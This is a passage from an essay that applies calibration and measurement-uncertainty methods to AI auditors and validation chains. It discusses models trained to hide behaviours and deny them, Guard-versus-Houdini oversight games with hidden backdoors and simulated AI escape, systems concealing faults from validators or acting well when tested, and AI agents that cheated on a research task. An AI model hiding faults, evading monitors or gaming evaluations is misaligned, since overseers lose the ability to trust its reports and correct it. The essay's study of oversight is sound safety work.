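Labelled messages can calibrate a validator that reads one message at a time. Calibrating an auditor that investigates a whole model requires models with known faults, which researchers have started to build.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest set described here, 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess. The milder method taught the model to imitate answers that gave nothing away, and the harsher one also penalised answers that did.

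The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talked to each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A second AI model checked whether any guess was right. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, using varied openings written by a helper model. Without the helper, the same technique gave no improvement, partly because the agent never used it in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. The success rate is therefore a property of the whole combination of agent, tools and instructions. Calibrating a tool by itself would reveal little about how well an audit using it performs, just as calibrating one component of an instrument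 would not calibrate the instrument.

Success also varied greatly with the behaviour. Using conversation alone, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If we treated all 896 runs as independent, the 35.5% success rate would have a standard uncertainty of about 1.6 percentage points. But the next model audited may have a behaviour that was not among the 14 tested. If success rates differ between behaviours with a standard deviation of, say, 30 points, the average over 14 behaviours has a standard uncertainty of about 8 points, and the rate for any single new behaviour is far less certain.

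Human auditors have had mixed results in similar exercises. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. With only four teams, the 95% interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. In another experiment, teams that could only converse with the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. Human audits are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot investigate the same model again. AI agents can start afresh each time, which makes them easier to calibrate.

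The AuditBench success rates resemble sensitivities, but the experiment has no counterpart to specificity. Every model had a planted fault, and the agent knew it was looking for one. It always had to submit ten guesses, so it would have done the same for a sound model. This could be a problem because one of the tools, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, often led models to admit to faults they did not have. To estimate specificity, experimenters would have to include models without planted faults and let the auditor answer "none". Those models would also need care, since Sheshadri and colleagues note that their base model had quirks of its own.

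Nobody can calculate how much a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden fault without knowing the auditor's specificity. Suppose experts put the chance of a serious hidden fault in a new system at 20%, and the auditor wrongly flags 5% of sound systems (a specificity of 95%). If its sensitivity is 35.5%, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance of a fault to about 15%. At a sensitivity of 58%, the chance falls to about 10%. A developer's truthful report that an AI auditor found no hidden faults could therefore be very weak evidence that the system has none.

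AI models also did much of the work behind these numbers. A Claude model wrote the demonstration conversations, other models checked that the planted behaviours were present, and another marked the agent's guesses. The marking is also a measurement, with its own error. If the marker accepted 5% of wrong guesses and rejected 5% of correct ones, the 35.5% would become 33.9% after correction. The correction is small, but calibrating one AI validator already relies on several other models. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that capable agents of this kind could help audit new models before release, which would make the auditor a link in a validation chain.

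### Planted faults and natural ones

Calibration assumes that reference cases behave like real ones. Laboratory medicine calls a reference material commutable if measuring methods respond to it as they do to patients' samples. Manufacturers often have to process blood serum to preserve it, which can change how an analyser responds to the serum.

Suppose a reference serum has a certified value of 100 units, but an analyser shows 90 because a preservative in the serum interferes with the reaction. Patients' samples contain no preservative, and the analyser reads them correctly. Staff who calibrate to the reference will raise every patient's result by a ninth, so a true value of 180 will be reported as 200. The calibration introduces this error even though the certified value is right and the staff followed the procedure.

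The same failure occurred with AI judges in Fiedler's biology comparison. The comparison used one model's answers as reference material for another, and correcting the marks made the results worse.

Planted faults might fail in this way too. People train one particular fault into a model, usually in a short burst at the end of its training, whereas a natural fault would emerge from the whole of training, perhaps without anyone intending it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's internal workings, which may make planted faults easier to find.

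The results of Sheshadri and colleagues show that the reference cases are not interchangeable, so they cannot all stand in for natural faults. All four groups of models had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in training method. Averaged over the sets of tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the harsher one. On the second group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve additional tools than with conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which training method comes closest to the difficulty of auditing future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

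If the sensitivity of the message-reading validator were equally uncertain, the effect could be large. With 3% of messages flagged and a specificity of 99%, a sensitivity of 51.3% gives a true rate of 4.0%, while a sensitivity of 22.2% gives 9.4%. This gap is several times larger than the 0.65 points in the earlier budget, and collecting more reference cases of the same kind would not narrow it.

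Laboratories test commutability by measuring patients' samples and the reference material with two or more methods, then checking whether the methods relate to each other in the same way for both. An AI version would compare planted faults with accidental faults that developers discovered later. If several validators ranked and detected both kinds about equally well, planted faults would be a reasonable substitute. But the accidental faults available for such a test have already been found, so they may be easier to detect than those still hidden. Some systems may also behave well whenever they recognise a test. Both effects would make a validator's sensitivity look higher than it is, and the corrected fault rate would then be too low.

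Developers could learn more by planting the same fault at several strengths. A validator might catch a model that deceives after half its failures and miss one that deceives after 2% of them. Plotting detection rate against fault strength would show the weakest fault the validator can reliably find, much as a chemist reports the lowest concentration a method can detect. Developers would then no longer quote a sensitivity measured only on blatant faults, though they still wouldn't know whether planted faults resemble natural ones.

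### What a validator's certificate would contain

A laboratory that sends a standard to NIST gets back a report stating one or more values with their uncertainties. The report also confirms that NIST carried out the procedures needed to make the values valid and traceable. According to Possolo and colleagues, certificates for reference materials also give the intended use, instructions and the date the certification expires. NIST can revise the numbers later. In 2019 it reissued a 1999 certificate for a type of cast iron after re-evaluating the uncertainties.

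A certificate for an AI validator could follow the same pattern:

| Certificate from a metrology institute | Certificate for an AI validator |
|---|---|
| The particular item, at the time of the test | The exact model version, instructions, tools and settings, with the date |
| Values with uncertainties | Sensitivity and specificity with intervals, for each type and strength of fault |
| The reference | The reference cases: how people made them, who labelled them and how well the labellers agreed |
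| Intended use and instructions | The systems and situations to which the error rates should apply, with evidence of commutability |
| Expiry date | A date, or a change in the validator or its targets, after which the error rates lapse |

Researchers have already proposed much of the right-hand column. Arawjo asks for the judge's exact version and prompt, how cases were sampled for labelling, and proof that the judge wasn't tuned on the same data. Fiedler asks for sensitivity, specificity and *J*, each with an interval, and for a separate check whenever a calibration is shared between models.

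The most detailed proposal is *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of 45 questions for anyone who uses an AI judge. Some cover matters a metrologist would not normally record, such as whose values the criteria embed, what harm a wrong result could cause and whether the test should take place at all. Others cover whether the user has tested the judge for validity and reliability, and when the user plans to retire it. But none of the 45 questions explicitly requires a sensitivity, a specificity or an interval. A user could answer them all conscientiously and still produce only a good record of what happened, which is traceability in the looser sense that JCGM warns about.

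AI developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. The system card would be the natural place for a validator's certificate. If a card reports that an earlier model searched the new one for hidden goals and found none, readers need to know which model searched, which model judged the findings, and how often that combination finds goals that people have planted. Without this information, readers have only an indication, not a measurement result.

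As with any claim of traceability, the provider would have to support the certificate's figures, and the user or an independent body would have to assess them. NIST forbids customers from using its calibration results in advertising to suggest that NIST endorses a product or that the results apply to similar items. A comparable rule for AI would prevent a developer from citing one version's audit to market the next.

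The division of responsibility works less well when one developer builds the validator, makes the reference cases, runs the calibration and then relies on the validator's verdict to release its own system. Outsiders could check the calibration only if they had access to the validator and to reference cases the developer had not used for tuning. Publishing those cases would make checking easier, but developers could then train on them, deliberately or by accident, so an independent body would have to keep some secret.

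## Validators that are weaker than the systems they check

In an ordinary calibration, a better instrument checks a worse one. A common rule for how much better it must be is that the uncertainty of the calibration should be no more than a quarter of the permitted error of the instrument being checked. If a shop's weight may be wrong by up to 4 milligrams in either direction, the laboratory that checks it needs an expanded uncertainty of 1 milligram or less. Expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard uncertainty, and gives a range around the measured value that should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

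The four-to-one rule is a rough substitute for calculating the risk of accepting a faulty instrument. NASA's *Estimation and Evaluation of Measurement Decision Risk* (2010) explains that the US calibration standard, Z540.3, allows the ratio only where calculating that risk is impractical. Otherwise, the risk must be below 2%, according to *TUR is not enough* (2021), a calibration company's paper. NASA calls the ratio crude, mainly because it ignores how many instruments were faulty to begin with. If the errors of the shop weights are normally distributed around zero, a laboratory using the four-to-one ratio will wrongly accept about 0.9% of the weights it tests when 95% of them are within their limits, but about 2.2% when only 70% are.

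The ratio can also improve without any improvement in measurement. *The Guidelines for Expressing Measurement Uncertainties and the 4:1 Test Uncertainty Ratio* (Song, 1997) describes how US laboratories changed their method of calculating uncertainty in the 1990s. They stopped simply adding the components together and began quoting two standard deviations instead of three. Calculated uncertainties often fell by half or more, which at least doubled the ratios.

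The same rule would require a standard uncertainty of about 0.12 percentage points for a 1% limit on an agent's deception rate, although strictly it covers only tolerances with both an upper and a lower limit. The message-reading validator in the previous section had a standard uncertainty of 0.65 points. More reference cases would reduce that uncertainty, but only if the validator's error rates carry over to the new system. That is doubtful in a validation chain because the weaker party judges the stronger, the reverse of a calibration chain.

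Metrologists, too, sometimes lack a reference that is much more accurate than the item they are checking. NASA notes that the tolerances of some modern products rival or exceed the accuracy of primary standards. Laboratories then have to calculate the risks in detail, but they don't face the added problem that a more capable AI system may be better at concealing its errors.

### Why old error rates may not hold

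In the earlier example, a validator with a sensitivity of 60% flagged 3% of messages, which meant a true deception rate of 3.4%. Suppose the next generation of agents deceives users after 10% of failures, but skilfully enough that the validator catches only 20% of cases. Its specificity is still 99%, so it now flags 2.9% of messages. Anyone who corrects that figure with the old sensitivity will report a true rate of 3.2% and conclude that the new agents are slightly more honest, when they actually deceive users about three times as often.

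Sensitivity might fall in this way for several reasons. A more capable agent may write programs and work logs that the validator cannot follow, even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything. It may work out what the validator looks for and avoid it. It may also have faults that no earlier system was capable of, so no reference case includes them. Specificity can fall as well, if the validator starts flagging sound work because it doesn't understand it. Sensitivity and specificity could also rise instead, since a more capable agent may explain its work more clearly. The old figures alone aren't enough to tell which of these has happened.

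### The cosmic distance ladder

Astronomers have a similar problem with distance. They can measure the distance to nearby objects directly, by geometry, but they need distances far beyond that range to find out how fast the universe is expanding. Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Distance Network*, put the limit of geometric methods at about 10 million parsecs, and more often at 100,000 (a parsec is about 3.26 light years). Measuring the expansion requires objects beyond about 100 million parsecs. So astronomers calibrate one method on nearby objects, use it further out, and calibrate the next method there. The best-known version of this distance ladder has three rungs:

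1. **Parallax.** As the Earth goes round the Sun, a nearby star appears to shift against the background. The size of the shift gives its distance by trigonometry. Astronomers use this method on Cepheids, stars that brighten and dim regularly, and use other geometric methods for a few nearby galaxies.
2. **Cepheids.** Cepheids with longer cycles are more luminous. Once astronomers know the luminosity for a given cycle, they can find the distance to any Cepheid from how bright it looks. A star that looks a hundredth as bright as an identical one is ten times as far away.
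3. **Type Ia supernovae.** These exploding stars reach similar peak luminosities and are visible at enormous distances, but they are too rare for many to occur within reach of geometry. Astronomers calibrate them in galaxies that also contain Cepheids, as *A Review on Resolving the Hubble Tension via Late-Universe Physics* (2026) describes, and then use them in much more distant galaxies.

The distances and speeds of those galaxies give the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. An error on a lower rung affects every rung above it. If Cepheids were 10% more luminous than astronomers believed, all their distances would be about 5% too short and their Hubble constant about 5% too high. Observing more supernovae would not correct this error.

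The ladder works only if the ranges of neighbouring methods overlap, so that astronomers can apply both to the same galaxies, and if the objects behave alike in both ranges. A Cepheid in a distant galaxy must have the same luminosity as a nearby one with the same pulsation period, apart from differences astronomers can correct for. They test this second condition by measuring distances to the same supernova host galaxies with other types of star. Using one telescope for both near and distant Cepheids also helps, because errors in its brightness scale then cancel.

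Casertano and colleagues combined these methods and several others into a network. Their uncertainty budget records the size of each error and which measurements share it, because two methods that rely on the same nearby galaxy will both be wrong if its distance is wrong. They also checked how much their value for the Hubble constant, which is measured in kilometres per second per million parsecs, depended on any one method.

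| Version of the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.50 ± 0.81, an uncertainty of 1.1% |
| Every available method | Uncertainty falls to 0.9% |
| Without Cepheids, or without the main alternative, a method based on red giant stars | The value hardly changes |
| Other properties of galaxies in place of Type Ia supernovae | The value changes by less than 0.1, but the uncertainty doubles |

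### What the Hubble disagreement can settle

Astronomers can also infer the Hubble constant from the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. They fit the standard model of cosmology to it and calculate how fast the universe should be expanding today. Casertano and colleagues use 67.24 ± 0.35 as the result for comparison. It differs from the local value by 6.26, with a standard uncertainty of √(0.81² + 0.35²), or about 0.88, so the two values are 7.1 standard uncertainties apart. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2026), a later review, combines seven routes to get 73.30 ± 0.92 and still finds a gap of more than five standard uncertainties between local measurements and the value from the early universe.

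The explicit budget makes chance an implausible explanation for a gap this large. A mistake confined to Cepheids is also an implausible explanation, since removing them makes little difference. To bring the local value down to 67.24, correcting an unrecognised error would have to increase all the distances by about 9%, roughly eight times the stated uncertainty.

A budget cannot show whether such an error exists, because it contains only the errors people thought to include. The standard model of cosmology could also be wrong, in which case both sets of measurements might be sound. Casertano and colleagues consider a combination of several unrecognised errors increasingly unlikely, but the cause of the disagreement remains unknown.

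Astronomers know about the problem only because they have a second way to estimate the same quantity. A similar error in a validation chain might not appear in its uncertainty budget. To detect it, a developer would need another way to estimate the deception rate that shared as little as possible with the chain, such as investigating incidents in real use.

The astronomers' procedure is also worth copying. They invited competing groups, voted on which methods to include in the baseline before calculating anything, and committed to publishing whatever value came out. A developer could likewise commit to its validators, exclusions and rule for combining results before testing a new system. Otherwise it could drop a validator because it disliked the result.

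### The overlap between two generations

For AI validators, the overlap would be cases that a newer validator can judge and an older one can judge with known error rates. Suppose people can tell whether an agent has lied about a short program. They calibrate validator A on short programs and show that it also works on medium-sized ones. They then use A's verdicts on medium-sized programs to calibrate validator B, and apply B to entire software systems that neither they nor A could check. The medium-sized programs correspond to the galaxies that contain both Cepheids and supernovae.

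This satisfies the first condition. The second would require a lie about an entire software system to leave the same kinds of evidence as a lie about a medium-sized program. People could test part of this by setting aside the largest programs they can still check at great expense, predicting the validator's error rates on them from its results on smaller ones, and seeing whether the prediction holds. If it failed, they would have no reason to trust the validator on anything larger. Success would give them evidence only for programs up to that size.

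Some AI research already reports a range over which its results hold. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, an AI system found training methods that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones used to develop them. This result concerns repairs to models, not the accuracy of validators, but a validator's certificate could state its range in the same way.

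The analogy with astronomy is weakest on the second condition, because stars don't respond to astronomers' methods. If a developer trains an AI system to satisfy a validator, the system may learn to be honest, or it may learn which lies the validator misses. Its behavior could be the same in both cases wherever people can check, and different elsewhere.

### Success against the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win ten games out of eleven. For each game, they gave every model one rating as a Guard and another as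 a Houdini, then plotted these against its Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a measure of general ability.

The last column of the table gives the predicted chance that oversight succeeds when the final Houdini is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
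| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis barely | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

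These numbers are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two players were 400 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis didn't significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. The prediction that the Guard will succeed only 10% of the time therefore relies on extending fitted lines beyond the data, and a validation chain has to justify that same step. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also far weaker than those of late 2026.

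The games differ from calibration in other ways. In Backdoor Code, a Guard that flagged every program would never lose, because the scoring has no penalty for false alarms. The Houdinis were instructed to deceive, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to deceive would be a more realistic test. They found that stronger models got more backdoors past the Guards only because more of their backdoors worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no harder to detect than one from a weak model. This is encouraging, but the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people.

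### When a chain beats a single step

The same work contains a mathematical model of what it calls nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. This is a validation chain in all but name. The model divides the total gap in general ability, *g*, into *n* equal steps and requires the Guard to win every time. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, the chance of success is

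*P* = [1 + 10^((*g*/*n* − *a*)/400)]^(−*n*)

where *a* is the Guard's lead over a Houdini of equal general ability. The table applies this to a total gap of 800 points.

| Guard's lead over an equal, *a* | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% |

Smaller steps make each game easier, but more games must be won. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best if the Guard has no lead over an equally capable Houdini. If the Guard has a large lead, a chain of smaller steps can turn an even chance of success into a fairly good one. A developer whose validators have such a lead would therefore have reason to make smaller jumps in capability between generations. These results assume that the games are independent, and the researchers tested only single steps.

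The case for a chain therefore depends on whether validators have an advantage over equally capable systems. Many researchers expect that they do, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Solving a sudoku may take half an hour, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. Similarly, multiplying the factors of a large number to confirm them is easier than finding them.

A checker may not need to reach a verdict. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes a method in which a weaker model comments on a stronger model's answers without solving the problem or judging whether the answers are right. The stronger model uses the comments to revise its answers, then is trained to give the improved answers without help. The comments have to be useful and not misleading, but the stronger model supplies most of the knowledge. The method works if the stronger model merely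 failed to apply knowledge it already had. It offers less protection if the model is concealing something, because the revision depends on the model's cooperation.

The sudoku argument also applies better to finding faults than to ruling them out. One input that triggers a backdoor is enough to prove that it exists, but no single input can prove that a program has no backdoor. A validation has to show that faults are absent, or at least rare. A deceptive system can also choose where to hide a fault, and it has reason to pick the places that are hardest to check.

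*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that no general procedure can determine whether a self-modifying system will keep a safety property after its next change, and that adding a second overseer to check the first only moves the problem up a level. A series of certificates, one for each stage, therefore can't guarantee that the property will last. This is a serious objection to anyone who promises a proof of alignment. It matters less here because a calibration certificate doesn't promise that an instrument will stay accurate forever either, and validators can measure error rates on particular cases without guaranteeing every possible one.

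### Learning from a weaker teacher

Other research examines whether a strong model has to inherit a weak model's errors. In experiments that followed *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a small model labels examples, a larger model trains on those imperfect labels, and researchers score the larger model against correct answers withheld from training. They hope the larger model already understands the task, so that it learns from the labels what people want and disagrees with the labels that are wrong. This matters for a validation chain because an older validator's verdicts might become training data for a newer one.

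*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports that earlier work showed students can outperform their teachers but still fall short of models trained on correct labels. Researchers often express the result as the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the student is no better than its teacher and 1 means it matches a model trained on correct labels.

AI agents achieved the highest score described here. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning existing methods on the task of predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. The best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for a total of 800 hours and reached 0.97.

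The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks or larger models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse. The original experiment used two small models. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, it gained only half a point, within the noise. They suspect that their simple scoring method caused this, but a calibration based on the small models would still have greatly overestimated the gain.

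The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one of them noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Anthropic concludes that the main difficulty in alignment research could shift from producing ideas to evaluating them, which casts some doubt on the view that checking is the easy part.

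Other work helps explain when a weak teacher fails. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's errors that depend on how well the teacher handles new cases and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that weak labels become much less useful when the teacher is unfamiliar with the data, and the student sometimes performs worse than its teacher. A validator judging a new generation is likely to face unfamiliar data too. The experiments may also understate how much generations differ. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, the strong and weak models differ only in size, whereas future systems may also reason and plan differently.

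### Experiments with several links

Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a chain of chess-playing language models. The first teacher, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles. It labelled puzzles with its predicted best moves, and a small separate network used the teacher's internal activity to estimate which labels were right. A larger model trained on the labels rated most likely to be right, then became the next teacher. The process continued up to a model with 14 billion parameters.

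| How the 14-billion-parameter model learned | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Directly from the first teacher, unfiltered labels | 38.1% |
| Through the chain, unfiltered labels | 39.1% |
| From the dataset's own answers | 40.0% |
| Directly from the first teacher, filtered labels | 44.1% |
| Directly from the 8-billion-parameter model, filtered labels | 46.1% |
| Through the chain, filtered labels | 48.2% |

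The chain helped only slightly until the researchers filtered the labels, and they had to train the filter on puzzles with known answers. In metrological terms, they calibrated the teacher's reliability against an outside reference. The filter also worked on new datasets with the same format but became less accurate when the type of task changed. It tended to select easier puzzles, which is good for training a student but would leave the difficult cases unchecked in validation.

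Two other experiments from 2026 also relied on outside checks. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans*, an AI agent improved a model for mapping land cover over eight generations, starting from six labelled satellite images. Each generation learned from labels produced by the best earlier version. A sealed verifier, whose data the agent could not see, scored every generation, so the researchers didn't have to rely on any model's evaluation of its successor. The score rose from 56.7 to 61.9.

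In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), groups of AI agents trained on their own work. On a planning benchmark, a new generation replaced the old one only if its measured gain was at least 1.645 times the gain's standard error, so a generation that was no better would pass about 5% of the time. A developer could use the same kind of rule to require convincing evidence that a successor is no more deceptive than its predecessor. But the benchmark used a simulator to check whether the plans worked, and no simulator reveals whether an AI system is honest.

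All three experiments measured skill at tasks with a reliable outside score, not whether one generation could detect misaligned behaviour in the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls for matched comparisons to test whether oversight remains effective after people or AI systems change the process that produces new models.

Researchers could plant the same faults, at the same strengths, in several generations of models and run each older validator on every newer generation. They could then plot sensitivity against the capability gap, predict the sensitivity for the next generation, and publish the prediction before testing it. If the predictions were accurate over several generations, a developer would have grounds to use a validator on a system somewhat stronger than the validator, with an allowance for the size of past prediction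 errors. The evidence would cover only gaps of the size tested and faults that people knew how to plant.

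## Combining the uncertainty of all the links

A developer who had calibrated every validator in a chain would have at least one uncertainty for each link. The proposal's third premise is that these uncertainties combine by a known rule. Metrologists have a rule that works for a score passed from one link to the next, provided people know how the errors are related. However, it does not account for the possibility that a misaligned system has passed validation and is now helping to validate its successors.

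### The rule metrologists use

The rule comes from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which JCGM (2008) publishes. It starts with a measurement model, an equation for the measurand *Y* in terms of everything it depends on:

*Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ)

In one of JCGM's examples, the power that a resistor gives off as heat depends on the voltage and the resistance. The resistance changes with temperature, so the temperature and the resistor's response to it are also inputs. The corrected deception rate in the earlier example also has a measurement model, and its inputs are the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity.

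Every input needs a standard uncertainty. In a Type A evaluation, it comes from the scatter of repeated observations. If 20 temperature readings have a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, their average has a standard uncertainty of 1.49/√20, or 0.33 °C.

A Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, and JCGM gives methods for turning it into a standard deviation. If a handbook states that an error "should not exceed" 0.40 units, and there is no reason to think one value within that range more likely than another, the standard uncertainty is 0.40/√3, or 0.23. If a machinist judges that there is a 50% chance that a part's length is within 0.04 mm of a stated value, and the distribution is assumed to be normal, the standard uncertainty is 1.48 × 0.04, or about 0.06 mm.

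Type A and Type B describe only how someone evaluated an uncertainty, and both types enter the calculation in the same way. JCGM therefore rejects equating Type A with random errors and Type B with systematic ones. Type A isn't always more reliable than Type B. For example, a standard deviation estimated from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%.

Each input also has a sensitivity coefficient, which is the change in the result when the input increases by one unit. This is a different quantity from a validator's sensitivity. In the deception example, the corrected rate was 3.4% at a validator sensitivity of 60%. Raising that sensitivity by one percentage point would lower the corrected rate by about 0.057 points, so the coefficient is −0.057. The validator's sensitivity had a standard uncertainty of 4.9 points, so it contributed 4.9 × 0.057 ≈ 0.28 points to the budget.

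With *c* for the coefficients, *u* for the standard uncertainties and *r* for the correlation between two inputs, the combined variance is

*u*²(*y*) = Σ *cᵢ*² *u*²(*xᵢ*) + 2 Σ *cᵢ* *cⱼ* *u*(*xᵢ*) *u*(*xⱼ*) *r*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

where the second sum covers every pair of inputs once. If the inputs are independent, the second sum is zero, and contributions of 3 and 4 combine to 5. If they are fully correlated and push the result in the same direction, 3 and 4 make 7.

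JCGM gives an example in which leaving out the second sum understates the uncertainty. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohms, and connects them end to end. Treating the ten values as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the total resistance. The correct uncertainty is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten resistors equally.

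Finally, people can multiply the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor to get the expanded uncertainty. The usual factor is 2, and a factor of 3 raises the level of confidence to about 99%. JCGM warns that levels close to 100% are especially doubtful, because they depend on the extreme ends of the distribution, which are poorly known. An ordinary budget therefore can't support a credible claim that the chance of an error is one in a million, whatever the coverage factor.

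### The budget for a steel gauge block

A gauge block has two flat, parallel faces a precise distance apart, and workshops use it to check their measuring instruments. *Uncertainty and Dimensional Calibrations* (Doiron and Stoup, 1997) sets out the budgets behind NIST's calibrations of such items. NIST measures its master blocks with light waves, then compares most customers' blocks with a master of the same nominal length. The table gives the worked budget for a 50 mm steel block.

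| Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty, in nanometres | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the master block | 16 | At least ten measurements over three years |
| Reproducibility of the comparison | 10 | Records of the difference between two NIST blocks, measured during every calibration |
| Temperature difference between the blocks | 8.5 | Differences of up to 0.03 °C, treated as the limit of a range |
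| Shape of the blocks' faces | 8 | Disagreement between two methods |
| Thermal expansion of the customer's block | 4 | Variation among NIST's own blocks |
| Elastic deformation, sensor scale and instrument geometry | 2 each | Assumed limits, weekly sensor calibrations and experience with the instrument |
| Combined | 23 | Square root of the sum of squares |
| Expanded | 46 | Coverage factor of 2 |

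The expanded uncertainty is about one millionth of the length. The first row is the uncertainty from the link above in the chain, and the customer will enter NIST's combined figure as the first row of its own budget. Large entries contribute most of the total because the rule squares each entry. Halving the master block's uncertainty would reduce the total from 23 to 18 nanometres, but removing the three smallest entries would barely change it.

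A laboratory can estimate an uncertainty it can't observe directly, as Doiron and Stoup did for the budget's entry on the shape of the faces. They compared 58 pairs of blocks both with light waves and mechanically. For perfectly flat blocks, the two methods should give the same difference in length, but the disagreements had a standard deviation of 17 nanometres. Subtracting the known scatter of the two methods, 14 and 5 nanometres, in quadrature leaves √(17² − 14² − 5²), or about 8 nanometres, which they attributed to the faces.

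Developers could do the same with two validators that score the same set of AI systems. If the scores differ by more than the two budgets predict, at least one budget is missing an entry. The comparison would not reveal errors that both validators share.

Doiron and Stoup set two conditions for using past records in a budget. The records must cover the causes of variation realistically, so the laboratory must treat its own check blocks as much like customers' blocks as possible. The records must also span enough changes in each cause. NIST recalibrates some thermometers and barometers once a year, so a few months of records would not include the variation from recalibration. Similarly, in AI, a validator's scores from one afternoon would not reflect the variation from changes in its instructions, its tools and the people who review its findings.

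### A score passed through five links

Suppose people score the first AI system's honesty on a 100-point scale, and the validator at each of five links then measures how far the next system's score differs from its predecessor's. The newest system's score is the first score plus five differences. Each difference has a standard uncertainty *u* of 2 points, and we can ignore the uncertainty of the first score. If the correlation *r* is the same between every pair of links, the rule for *n* links becomes

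*u*(total) = *u* √(*n* [1 + (*n* − 1) *r*])

| Correlation between links | Five links | Twenty links |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.5 points | 8.9 points |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 29 |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 10 | 40 |

A correlation of 0.1 adds less than a point to the uncertainty over five links but increases it by 70% over twenty. A developer could easily overlook a correlation that small because its effect on a short chain is hard to notice.

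To estimate the correlation, people could run all the validators on the same reference cases and check whether their errors rise and fall together. JCGM gives a formula for such paired observations and allows a judgement based on experience. Better still, JCGM suggests making the shared influence a separate input, which removes the correlation from the remaining inputs.

Suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because every validator learned from the same imperfect set of labelled transcripts. Each link's 2 points then combine a shared part and a separate part, each about 1.4 points. Over five links, the shared part grows to 7.1 points and the separate parts to only 3.2, which again combine to 7.7. Improving the labels would therefore help much more than running extra tests. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* recommends a similar approach for whole chains. Each error gets the same symbol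 wherever it appears, so the algebra shows whether shared errors add up or cancel.

A constant bias is worse than a random error of the same size. If every validator rates the new system one point too high relative to its predecessor, the newest system's score is 5 points too high after 5 links and 20 points too high after 20. Repeating the measurements doesn't reduce the bias. JCGM advises correcting a known bias instead of widening the uncertainty to cover it, but an unrecognised bias can't be included in the budget.

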